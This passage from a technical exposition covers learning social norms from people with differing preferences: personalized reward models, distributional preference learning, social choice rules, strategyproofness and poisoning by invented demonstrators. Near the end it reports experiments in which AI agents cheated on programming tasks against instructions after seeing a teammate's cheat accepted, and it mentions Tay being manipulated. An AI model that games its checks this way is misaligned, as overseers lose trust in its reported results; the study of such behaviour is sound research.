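| P-RLHF, extra weight | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% |

VPL and GPO both did worse for the minority than the pooled model did. GPO was wrong about the minority's choices nearly two-thirds of the time, though it was slightly more accurate for the majority than the pooled model. Zhao and colleagues explain that training adds up the errors over all comparisons, so common preferences supply most of the signal, and a model may never learn rare preferences even if it is able to represent them.

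That explains why the minority does badly, but not the extra harm from personalization, because the pooled model has the same imbalance. The extra harm probably comes from misplaced confidence, as in the corridor. A personalized model that mistakes an unusual user for a typical one applies the majority's preferences more strongly than the pooled model's compromise would. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and personalization doesn't always do this harm. P-RLHF, which is also personalized, did far better than pooling. On a second dataset, with simulated users who preferred different writing styles, VPL and GPO were within about two points of the pooled model's 31.5% for the minority.

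PAFO (Pareto fairness optimization) is meant to help the minority without hurting anyone else. It first trains a personalized model on everyone's data, and in practice this model specializes in the majority. It then continues training a copy on each minority group's comparisons. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist scored 86.7% for the minority but 74.5% for the majority, so it couldn't serve as the model for everyone.

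In the last stage, a single student model learns from both specialists. For each comparison, the specialist for that user's group supplies a margin, the difference between its rewards for the two answers. The student minimizes

α · (error on the user's choice) + (1 − α) · (mismatch with the specialist's margin)

where α sets the balance between the two. The student sees the user's embedding and earlier choices but no group label. After training, the system therefore no longer needs to know which group anyone belongs to.

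PAFO needs the group labels during training, and in this study they were perfect because Zhao and colleagues derived them from the simulated users' true reward functions. A designer with real traces would first have to find the groups, and a small group that the clustering missed would get no specialist. The test users had also supplied the training data, so the results don't show how PAFO treats new users.

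PAFO's advantage over simple reweighting was also small. The minority's 15 users made 300 test comparisons, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons. On the second dataset, PAFO led by about two points for both groups. Reweighting needs the same labels but no specialists, so it is sensible to try first.

Some evidence suggests that personalized models needn't neglect small groups. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested one on PRISM, whose raters are real people, and sorted the raters into groups with between 18 and 930 examples. Accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did. But a small group can have ordinary preferences. PAFO's minority consisted of the users who disagreed most with everyone else, which is a harder test and more relevant to norms.

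### The case for personalization, and three objections

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the model learns to be direct. A user in the minority on directness, formality and length gets an answer that is wrong for them in all three ways. High overall satisfaction can hide this, since the dissatisfied users are few and the satisfied ones have never seen the alternative.

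She also describes personalization as a Pareto improvement that helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. PAFO's results suggest that this is possible, but VPL's and GPO's show that personalization doesn't guarantee it.

Learning by group can turn into stereotyping. If a robot learns that most visitors from one country keep left, it may treat every visitor from there as a left-passer. Raj's results suggest that demographic labels can be poor guides. He compared raters' fitted lines with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. The only clear relationship was between gender and how high a rater's scores were in general, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. These figures concern the use of a rating scale, though, and demographic groups did help to predict which movies people watched in the test by Wang and colleagues. With partial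 pooling, the robot can start from the group's average and give more weight to the person's own behavior as it sees more of it. But it will still make mistakes at first with members whom the average doesn't fit.

Learning a norm for each person avoids stereotypes but requires a profile of each individual. Gârbacea acknowledges that systems can infer political views, health or sexual orientation from harmless-looking preferences, and that a model which knows someone's weaknesses could manipulate them. She replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation. This isn't convincing, because pressure to conform is different from persuasion aimed at one person's vulnerabilities. She makes a stronger case when she proposes that people be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and that designers collect only what they need. Reward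 features fit these proposals fairly well, since a person's profile is a short list of weights that a device could learn and keep locally. However, people can inspect those weights only if someone can explain what the features mean.

The most important objection to learning separate norms is that some norms have to bind everyone in a shared space. Gârbacea accepts this in part. She would let systems adapt their style, tone and level of detail freely, but adapt on sensitive topics only with safeguards. She would keep the standards for accuracy, safety and harm to third parties the same for everybody. Her test is whether a behavior mainly affects the user or also affects others.

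Preferences about chatbot answers often pass that test, but norms seldom do, because other people expect and enforce them. If a robot applies one person's rule about queues, it moves someone else back. Even in the corridor, where adapting to one person seems harmless, two people who approach together follow different norms 32% of the time, and then neither side suits both. A robot could adapt when it meets one person alone and keep right when several are near. The people who use the corridor, including the twenty who would rather it kept left, would still have to agree on that rule.

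## Keeping a distribution over norms and acting on it

The robot can keep both norms in view and record a 20% share for the left norm, instead of settling on one norm for the corridor or one for each person. When a stranger approaches, 20% is the probability that this person follows the left norm, and the robot can find out whether they do. If the robot is setting a rule for the whole corridor, the figure is the share of people who follow the left norm. The robot may know this share exactly, and people will still disagree however many recordings it collects.

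The two meanings call for different actions. Suppose a robot at the door of a room decides whether people wear shoes inside. Twenty percent of people hold that shoes must come off there. Each of them suffers a loss of 10 if shoes stay on, while everyone suffers a loss of 1 if shoes come off. For a single visitor whose norm the robot doesn't know, the expected loss is 2 with shoes on and 1 with shoes off. Asking first lowers it to 0.2, because only a visitor who holds the norm then has to take their shoes off. But if 100 people share the room, asking them all only confirms that twenty want shoes off, and the robot still needs a rule for deciding what to do when people disagree.

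### Inferring a partner's norm

A left pass in the corridor is 7/3 times as probable under the left norm as under the right norm, so each one multiplies the odds of the left norm by 7/3. The robot's belief in the left norm starts at 20% and rises to 37% after one left pass, 58% after two and 76% after three.

In 2015, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built this kind of inference into an industrial robot. The robot held a box while a person refinished its surface, and people differed in where they liked the box to be. Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by choosing the robot's moves as well as their own. The method then took three steps:

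1. A version of EM that assigns each demonstration wholly to one type sorted the demonstrations by which action tended to follow which. It found four types, which differed in the side the box moved to and in whether the robot tilted and lowered it.
2. Inverse reinforcement learning fitted a reward function to each type.
3. A planner chose the robot's moves for a new partner. It treated the position of the box as known and the partner's type as hidden, and it updated its belief in each type after every action.

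The planner maximizes the total reward expected under its current belief, including rewards earned later, after it has gathered more information. The robot could therefore let the person start and commit once it had observed enough of their movements.

Thirty-six other people tried the robot, and the analysis included 30 of them. Each worked with the learned version, a version whose types and rewards an expert had written by hand, and one they directed by voice. They rated the learned version better at anticipating their actions than the voice-directed one, and more responsive than the expert's. The task took 103 seconds on average with the learned version, 111 with the expert's and 107 with voice commands, but these differences were not statistically significant. Voice commands were faster when a few simple moves were enough, and some participants preferred to stay in control.

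The four types were preferences about a box, so the experiment isn't evidence about norms. It does show that a robot can learn types from one set of people and recognize them in others while working. A newcomer who fits none of the types is a problem for this design. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest starting with the nearest type and refining the model for that person.

### When a question is worth its cost

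A robot can also ask. *Value of Information*, a 2026 paper on when AI agents should put questions to users, applies a standard rule from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question q as

VoI(q) = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

The agent asks the question with the highest value, as long as that value exceeds the penalty for asking. If the answer would reveal everything relevant, the question's value equals the expected regret of acting now, which is how much worse the agent would do on average than if it acted with full information. According to *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of clarification questions in conversation, this explains why uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

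If the corridor robot knew a person's norm, it would take a compatible side 70% of the time. If it instead acts on a belief b that the person follows the left norm, that rate falls by 0.4 times the smaller of b and 1 − b. An honest answer from the person would recover this loss, which is 8 percentage points for a stranger (b = 20%), 15 for someone the robot has seen pass once on the left (37%), and 10 for someone it has seen pass three times on the left (76%). Suppose that stopping someone to ask is an eighth as bad as taking an incompatible side, or 12.5 points. The robot should then ask only the person it has seen pass once on the left. It should keep right for the stranger and left for the person with three left passes.

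Reducing uncertainty is useful only if it could change what the robot does. Seeing a stranger pass once gives the robot some evidence about their norm, but the robot would keep right whichever side the stranger took. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) criticizes systems that keep asking questions until their uncertainty falls below a threshold, and instead estimates how much each answer would improve the result. In a test of household planning, its method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, with about a fifth as many questions.

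The same paper found that asking is often inefficient when users can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In the corridor, watching also makes asking less useful. If the robot will meet someone ten times, knowing their norm from the start would add 0.8 compatible encounters compared with always keeping right. But if the robot updates its belief after each meeting, knowing the norm from the start adds only about 0.5.

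### A spread of scores for each option

When the disagreement lies in the population, the system needs a way to represent it. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of scores instead of one. In its simpler version, a neural network estimates an average score μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

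P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and estimates a probability for each, so it can represent an option that some people love and others hate.

The model can detect such an option because the option wins about half its comparisons, whether the alternative is good or bad. In a simulation, options numbered from 0 to 0.8 were worth their number to every rater, while higher ones were worth twice their number to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The model correctly gave the higher ones a wide spread. It needs several options to do this, so it wouldn't work in the corridor, where left and right are the only options.

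The method also measures disagreement in a whole dataset. The share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between options is

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²)

The r² was 0.89 on chatbot comparisons that raters had judged for helpfulness and 0.77 on those judged for harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when Siththaranjan and colleagues combined the two sets without labels. The drop reflected the raters' different standards, although the model couldn't identify those standards. Careless answers also widen the spread, so a low r² doesn't prove that raters follow different norms.

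*Diverging Preferences* (2024) later confirmed that models of this kind can identify answers that divide raters, while models with a single score treat those answers much like ones they agree on. It also found a training method that was better than the original mean-and-variance version at both predicting preferences and finding divisive answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers examine options with a wide spread by hand. A system can also act cautiously by ranking options by a low percentile of their scores. With the 1st percentile, the version with evenly spaced scores ranked a harmful answer above a safe one for 13.4% of trick prompts, compared with 32.1% when it used average scores and 25.1% for the ordinary pooled model. It was only two points less accurate than the pooled model at judging helpfulness. In the shoe room, the 1st percentile is −10 with shoes on and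 −1 with shoes off, so a cautious robot would choose shoes off. How small a group can be and still affect the ranking depends on the percentile. If fewer than 1% of people held the shoes-off norm, the 1st percentile with shoes on would be 0.

### Keeping each person's views together

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use the example of a building to raise an objection that applies to these spreads. Rooms A and B suit one group and bother the other, while room C does the opposite. Suppose the groups are equally large and a room is worth 1 to people it suits and −1 to people it bothers. A route through A and B is worth 2 to half the people and −2 to the rest, while one through B and C is worth 0 to everyone. A model that stores a separate spread for each room, and treats the rooms as independent, gives both routes a 25% chance of being worth −2. Even a cautious robot would then have no basis for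 choosing the fair route, through B and C. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this isn't a problem for a chatbot that people judge one answer at a time.

Their alternative, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), keeps a set of complete reward functions or policies. It needs no group labels and works as follows:

1. Start with many random candidates.
2. Shuffle the comparisons and go through them in order, dropping every candidate that ranks the pair wrongly. If this would drop all of them, skip the comparison.
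3. Copy the survivor into a new set, and repeat with fresh shuffles until the set is full.
4. Change the candidates slightly at random and start again.

If two groups disagree on every pair, the first comparison in the shuffle decides whose candidates survive. A group that supplies 20% of the comparisons so gets about 20% of the survivors, whereas a method that adds up errors over all comparisons would favor the majority every time. But a lapse can also come first, and if the method treated each single pass in the corridor as a comparison, 38% of the survivors would favor the left, almost twice the left-norm group's share.

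The name comes from a theorem that, with error-free answers, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal, which roughly means that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons right and more. This holds for reward functions if every group judges the same pairs. If one group judges only rules about shoes and the other only rules about food, a candidate that combines the first group's shoe rules with the second group's food rules could satisfy every comparison and displace both groups' real reward functions.

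POPL recovered both groups' rewards in the simulation with double-or-nothing options, where a Bayesian method recovered only one. It also learned to reach a goal through either of two doors, each preferred by a different group. When one group wanted a robot arm to move safely and the other wanted speed, POPL served both better than the baselines did. On the chatbot prompts, it preferred the harmful answer 17.6% of the time when using average scores and 15.0% when using a low percentile, so it was no better than the best cautious version of distributional preference learning. That fits the objection, which concerns sequences of steps. The groups were artificial, and those in the double-or-nothing simulation were equally common, so these results are weak evidence about small minorities.

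Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, also keep complete reward functions, but they require that, for every pair of answers, the fraction of reward functions that prefer one answer match the fraction of raters who do. They prove that a small set of functions can come close to this, and they learn the set without knowing which rater made which judgment. Matching these fractions doesn't always determine which preferences belong to the same people. If 20% of people want shoes off and 20% want phones away, the match is equally good whether or not these are the same people, and only records that link judgments to raters could show which is true.

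### Five rules for the shoe room

Knowing the spread doesn't tell the robot what to do when everyone has to share one rule. These are the results of five ways to decide, with costs per day:

| Rule | Shoes | Cost to each of the 20% | Cost to each of the 80% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | On | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimize the average cost | Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protect the worst-off group | Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
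| Sample by share | Off one day in five | 8.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Keep every prohibition | Off | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the rules agree here, but only because of these numbers. If a breach meant a loss of only 3 for the 20%, the average loss from keeping shoes on would be 0.6, and they would stay on under the averaging rule. If the loss were half a unit, less than the trouble of untying laces, they would also stay on under the rule that protects the worst-off group. They would still come off only under the rule that keeps every prohibition.

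Averaging also makes a group's protection depend on its size. A group of 5% would need to suffer more than 20 per person before averaging favored taking shoes off, and a group of 1% more than 100. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) discusses an extreme case where 99% of people have completely different preferences from the other 1%. Maximizing total welfare then means serving only the majority. If the system must leave every type better off than before, total welfare usually falls, especially when one type dominates the population.

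Protecting the worst-off group, often called the max-min rule, ignores group size. If one person in a thousand suffered a harm of 1.1 from a breach, everyone would have to take their shoes off. This makes the rule sensitive to mistakes in grouping, because a group of five identified by mistake has as much influence as a real group of eighty.

Chakraborty and colleagues use this rule in MaxMin-RLHF. They first learn a reward model for each group with a form of EM that assigns each rater wholly to one group. They then train a single language model in small steps. At each step, they find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current model and improve the model for that group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

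In a small test with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated raters favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's, judging by the preferences of whichever group did worse.

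| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The advantage over pooling with equal groups is between 1 and 6 points, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts. The advantage over pooling with unequal groups looks large, but the equal-group comparison is fairer because Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning their group models from an even mix of raters. The movie test is also an easy case because a review can be both positive and short, whereas a person can't keep their shoes on and take them off at the same time.

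### Which rules choices can support

Shirali and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer averages. Some rules rank options by combining the types' rewards for each option into one number. If such a rule must give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits people's choices, then under weak conditions it has to rank options by a weighted sum of the types' rewards. This excludes the max-min rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards.

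The proof uses the fact that choices reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards must not change the ranking. A given difference in that type's reward between two options must therefore count equally whether the two rewards are high or low, and a continuous rule with this property is a weighted sum.

Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which option max-min favors, even though everyone still makes the same choices. In the shoe room, the 20% have rewards of −10 with shoes on and −1 with shoes off, and the 80% have 0 and −1. The lowest reward is −10 with shoes on and −1 with shoes off, so max-min favors taking them off. Adding 20 to both rewards of the 20% makes them 10 and 19. The lowest reward is then 0 with shoes on and −1 with shoes off, both from the 80%, so max-min favors keeping them on. The average favors taking them off by exactly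 1 in both cases.

A defender of max-min can reply that what matters is how much each group loses compared with its own best option. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, a 2012 paper on decisions for people whose utilities are uncertain, calls this loss regret. For decision d and utility function u, *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines it as

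R(d, u) = max over d′ of u(d′) − u(d)

Any constant we add, however large, cancels when we compute regret. With shoes on, the 20% have a regret of 9 and the 80% have none, while with shoes off, the 80% have a regret of 1 and the 20% have none. Minimizing the largest regret therefore means taking shoes off.

The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because an option's regret also depends on the other options. Shirali and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't cover Borda count for the same reason, and they attribute Borda count's faults to this dependence. Minimax regret has a similar fault. Suppose someone proposes a party in the room, worth 12 to each of the 80% and −30 to each of the 20%. The largest regret is now 12 with shoes on, 13 with shoes off and 29 with the party. The rule rejects the party, but adding it as an option changes the rule's choice from shoes off to shoes on.

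Another reply is to set a floor and maximize the average among the rules that meet it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) calls this harm-bounded alignment. The floor could be that nobody is worse off than under a random model, which also removes the constant. But when two options conflict sharply, few rules meet this floor. If the random model flips a coin about shoes, the 20% accept only rules under which shoes come off at least half the time, and the 80% accept only rules under which they come off at most half the time. The coin flip is the only rule both groups accept, and its average cost is 1.5.

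The theorem applies only if choices are all the designer has, so the simplest reply is to collect more than choices. If people can report how bad each outcome is on a scale they share, the constants are known. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues also describes results in which two comparisons per person are enough to optimize any welfare rule, given certain assumptions about the form of the rewards. The results depend partly on those assumptions. For example, if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, an option with none of the features is worth zero to everyone, which fixes the constants by definition.

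Averaging also relies on such assumptions. If two groups suffer equally from a breach of a norm but one answers carelessly, a Bradley–Terry model will estimate smaller reward differences for that group, and the average will give it less weight.

### Taking turns

Sampling by share applies each norm in proportion to the number of people who hold it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to randomize. If half the raters prefer each of two options, a system that optimizes a learned reward can end up almost always choosing the same one, which leaves the other half unsatisfied.

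Swamy and colleagues favor a different rule from sampling by share. They look for a probability distribution over options whose samples a random rater prefers at least as often as those of any rival distribution it is compared with. In the shoe room, this means shoes on every day, because 80% prefer that. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that the rule doesn't mix options when one beats every other by a majority. It therefore protects minorities only when there are ties or cycles, such as when one majority prefers a to c, another prefers c to d, and a third prefers d to a.

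Sampling by share works well for things like recipe suggestions, where variety is welcome and a bad match does little harm. The system should draw one whole norm and keep it for the entire task, since drawing a new one at each step could produce a route or a meal that suits nobody. Sampling is a poor compromise for prohibitions, because the 20% would still see their rule broken four days out of five, and nobody would know in advance which days. If the room is open five days a week, a posted schedule with shoes off every Monday would give the same shares and let people plan.

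### Combining prohibitions

The robot could instead avoid everything that any group forbids. This works in the shoe room because nobody forbids bare feet. The robot doesn't need to estimate how bad a breach would be, and the other groups lose little if they only find the rule inconvenient.

Obeying every group's prohibitions can leave few permitted actions, though. If each group independently forbids a random tenth of the possible actions, about 35% remain with ten groups and 0.5% with fifty. Two groups can rule out every useful action if one forbids passing on the left and the other forbids passing on the right.

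Some of the prohibitions will also be false, because the demonstrators just happened never to do those things. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by using demonstrations of many tasks. A robot that combines the prohibitions of several groups also combines these errors, and small groups with few traces will contribute more than their share of them.

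Methods that assume a shared prohibition can make the opposite mistake. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a 2024 method by Lindner and others that treats behavior as safe if its average features lie between those of the demonstrations. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's reward function. But if the designers applied it to a mixed group, wearing shoes in the room would count as safe because 80% of people do it. If the corridor robot recorded only positions, walking down the middle would count as safe because it lies between left and right.

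Proportional veto power is a compromise between majority rule and keeping every prohibition. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) explains it as the principle that x% of the people should be able to veto x% of the options. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes the version for a finite list of options, which always leaves at least one option available. With m options and n people, the rule never selects an option that more than n/m people rank last. Twenty people out of 100 therefore can't block shoes when the only choice is on or off, but they could block their least favorite of six options. The result thus depends on how the designers list the options. If they list boots, sneakers and sandals separately, a veto against one leaves the others.

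### What a breach costs

The choice between these rules often depends on how much a breach hurts the people who hold the norm, which the traces don't record. The robot can learn from behavior that 20% of people take their shoes off, but not how much it hurts them when others don't. Someone who always complies would behave the same way whether a breach did them 2 units of harm or 200. Occasional lapses provide a little evidence, since people should lapse less when more is at stake, but a careful person with a mild norm can look just like a careless person with a strong one. Whether people take off their own shoes is also poor evidence of how much they mind when others keep theirs on.

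Designers can look at what people give up to avoid a breach, for example by leaving the room or waiting outside until it is clean. When people compare answers, the time they take to respond is another sign of how strong their preference is, according to Halpern and colleagues' survey. Designers can also ask people directly, and they may not need a precise answer. With a group of 20%, designers using the averaging rule need to know only whether the harm from a breach is more or less than 5.

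So asking a question can be worthwhile even when the robot knows exactly how many people hold each norm. Suppose the designers think a breach is equally likely to mean a loss of 2 or 10 for each of the twenty people. Without asking, their best choice is shoes off, with an average loss of 1 per person per day. If they knew which figure was right, they would choose shoes on if the loss was 2, and the expected loss would fall to 0.7. For 100 people, that saves 30 units a day, which would soon outweigh the effort of a short survey if people answered it honestly.

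## Protecting the learned norms from false, copied and outdated traces

A survey about shoes gives people a reason to lie. If the robot has everyone take their shoes off whenever the 20% report losing more than 5 from a breach, people who really lose 3 can get their way by reporting 10. Traces can also mislead the robot, because the people in them may be invented, or may have been performing for the robot, copying someone else, or acting on a norm they have since dropped.

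### Invented demonstrators

Suppose someone adds 25 invented people to the one-pass corridor record, all of them passing on the left. The record then has 63 left passes out of 125, and a pooled robot that takes the more common side switches to the left. It then takes a compatible side with real people 38% of the time instead of 62%. Adding 25 people is enough because 24 of the real left passes were lapses by right-norm people. If nobody lapsed, the attacker would need to add 61.

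A mixture fitted to three passes per person holds up better. These are the best-fitting values if each invented person passes on the left all three times:

| | Real people only | With 25 invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Right type's passes on the right | 70% | 68% |
| Left type's passes on the left | 70% | 94% |
| Left type's share | 20% | 30% |

The invented people mostly join the left type, so they distort the minority's norm and hardly change the majority's. The robot now estimates that left-norm people almost never lapse. It gives someone with two left passes out of three a 26% chance of following the left norm, down from 37%, so it is more likely to overlook a real left-norm person who lapsed once. A more careful attacker would have the invented people pass on the left only 70% of the time. The left type's share would then rise to 36% without anything in the traces looking odd.

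*Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for clusters of data points to which an adversary adds outliers. If the clusters are far apart, the error in a cluster's estimated center depends on the number of outliers relative to that cluster's size. Large clusters are therefore fairly safe, but the estimates for clusters smaller than the set of outliers can be much worse.

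Norms learned for each person are the hardest to attack with invented demonstrators. The robot will never meet the invented people, so the norms it learns for them do no harm in themselves. But those people can still affect the norms it learns for real people through anything the estimates share, such as the population average in partial pooling.

Attackers can also make up for small numbers with extreme behavior. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it a great many messages, some of them highly racist.

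When a robot keeps several norms in view, the effect of extreme demands depends on its decision rule. In the shoe room, suppose an invented person claims a loss of 20 whenever shoes come off. Under the rule that protects the worst-off group, this one person could keep everyone's shoes on if the robot accepts a group of one. Under the averaging rule, attackers would need six such people. Under majority rule, the size of the claimed loss doesn't matter, and attackers who wanted shoes off would have to invent 61 people. The rule that keeps every prohibition is as easy to attack as the worst-off rule, since one invented person who forbids bare feet would leave no permitted option.

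### Why people exaggerate

Real people can distort a pooled norm as well. Suppose three drivers teach a shared car how much distance to keep, and the car adopts the average of the distances they demonstrate. They prefer 20, 30 and 40 meters, so if they all demonstrate what they prefer, the car keeps 30. The third driver can raise that to 40 by demonstrating 70, because (20 + 30 + 70) / 3 = 40.

Fickinger and colleagues show that this works against maximum-entropy IRL in general, because the method matches average feature counts. If there are N demonstrators, the best lie is the trace whose features come closest to

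N · (the features the person wants the robot to have) − (the sum of everyone else's features)

They also prove that a computer can find this trace quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

Pooled comparisons have the same weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain by misreporting under Borda count, the rule that pooled preference learning follows. In the earlier example with three options, stopping beat keeping right by a Borda count of 70% to 60%. If 21% of all raters, about a third of those who follow the keep-right norm, falsely claimed to prefer the middle to stopping, stopping would fall to 59.5% and keeping right would win. If all the keep-right raters did this, the middle would come second, although nobody wants the robot there.

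This incentive to lie depends on how the system uses what it has learned. The Borda result matters when a system always picks the option with the highest reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers a model that instead chooses between two answers in proportion to their fitted probabilities. If raters make no errors and the training questions match the ones the model later faces, pooled training has the same average effect as answering each question the way a randomly drawn rater would. A rater who lies about a question then only makes the answer they dislike more likely. The drawback is that the system sometimes gives the unpopular answer.

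### What it costs to make honesty pay

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. When there are only two options, as in the corridor, a majority vote is strategyproof. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if people can have any preferences and the rule doesn't use chance, a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed person decide everything or allow at most two of the options to ever win.

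In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this theorem to prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. Suppose 100 people each have a different favorite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each. The second choice is worth almost 100 in total, but a strategyproof rule will mostly pick somebody's favorite, worth about 1 in total.

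Doing without strategyproofness can be just as bad. In another of their examples, one dishonest rater claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. Because the other raters have only mild preferences, a system that maximizes the average then chooses an option that is almost worthless to everyone.

The rule that protects the worst-off group can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two people and two options, which we can think of as routes. Person 1 cares only about speed, and person 2 cares equally about speed and quiet.

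| | Balanced route | Fast, noisy route |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Person 1, after lying | 0 | 0.75 |
| Person 2, true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lowest reward is 0.5 on the balanced route and 0.375 on the fast one, so the rule picks the balanced route. If person 1 pretends to hate quiet, the lowest reward on the balanced route falls to 0, and the rule picks the fast one. Person 1 gains by appearing to be the worst-off person, and person 2 loses.

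Their own method estimates each rater's reward weights, takes the median of each weight across raters, and chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable medians that the data allow. Using the median limits the effect of one rater's exaggeration. The three drivers' distances of 20, 30 and 40 meters have a median of 30, which stays the same if the third driver keeps 70 meters instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from that rater. The proof requires that the system can adjust each feature of its behavior without affecting the others.

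They also prove that the method approaches the best average result as raters and comparisons increase, but the proof treats the median and the average as nearly equal in a large population. In the shoe room, the two differ however many people there are. Eighty percent prefer shoes on by 1 unit and 20% prefer them off by 9, so the median favors shoes on and the average favors shoes off. The median is robust to liars because it doesn't depend on how extreme a report is, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to a minority with a great deal at stake.

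The strategyproof rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also have this drawback. One settles each question by a separate vote, and another follows a randomly drawn person. Both count only which side people take. If a breach meant a loss of 1,000 for each of the 20% in the shoe room, following a random person every day would mean an average loss of 160 per person, compared with 1 for taking shoes off. The paper proves that there is no limit to how bad this can get. But on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, following a random person lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit, because no small group cared intensely about something that most people mildly opposed. Designers can't count on the loss being limited if they suspect that a norm is sacred to a few people.

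A weaker guarantee against misreporting may be enough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method that aims to give groups influence in proportion to their size, and assumes that each group cares only about how often the system picks its favorite. Under that assumption, a group can gain by misreporting, but only a bounded amount, and it never gains by hiding its first choice.

Demonstrations have a protection that ratings lack, since people have to live with what they demonstrate. A driver who exaggerates on a real commute has to keep 70 meters away all the way to work while other cars cut in. Fickinger and colleagues model this by having each person maximize

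β · (value of their own behavior to them) + (value of the robot's behavior to them)

If rewards are whole numbers, any insincere demonstration reduces the demonstrator's reward by at least β, so honesty is best once β exceeds the most a person could gain from the robot. Smaller values of β help too. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when β rises from 0 to 1. Designers should therefore record ordinary driving where they can, and avoid staging demonstrations in which drivers lose nothing by being insincere.

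Payments can make it costly to give a false rating. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer. Some pay people for agreeing with one another, which would give a minority a financial reason to hide its norm. Bayesian truth serum avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Payments won't deter false ratings from someone who cares more about the outcome than the money.

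Designers can also search for profitable lies before deploying a rule. Drawing on experience with learned auctions, An and Du warn that a weak search can miss the most profitable lies and make a rule look safer than it is.

### Copied behavior

Mixture models treat demonstrators as independent once their types are known. Suppose ten colleagues walk to lunch together on three days and pass on the left each time. If they share a norm and each chose a side independently, their passes multiply the odds of the left norm over the right norm by about 100 billion. If nine of them were following the first, the odds are multiplied by only 13. In that second case, pooling counts each of the first person's choices ten times, a mixture model may treat the colleagues as a separate group, and a distribution over norms gives the left norm too large a share.

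A cluster like this may result from demonstrators copying one another rather than from a shared norm. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports preregistered experiments with AI agents that could see one another's work on programming problems. Although their instructions forbade cheating, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When agents moved on to a new problem and could no longer see anyone else's work, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated there too, compared with 32% of those who had started without any examples.

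Watching people when they are alone is an imperfect test, because they can keep a copied habit after the person they copied has gone. It is better to look at how each person behaved before seeing anyone else with the habit. The robot can also count people who walk together as one trace. Designers still should not dismiss everything that spread by imitation, since many real norms start that way. If the colleagues begin to object when someone passes them on the right, they have a norm, even if they first copied the habit.

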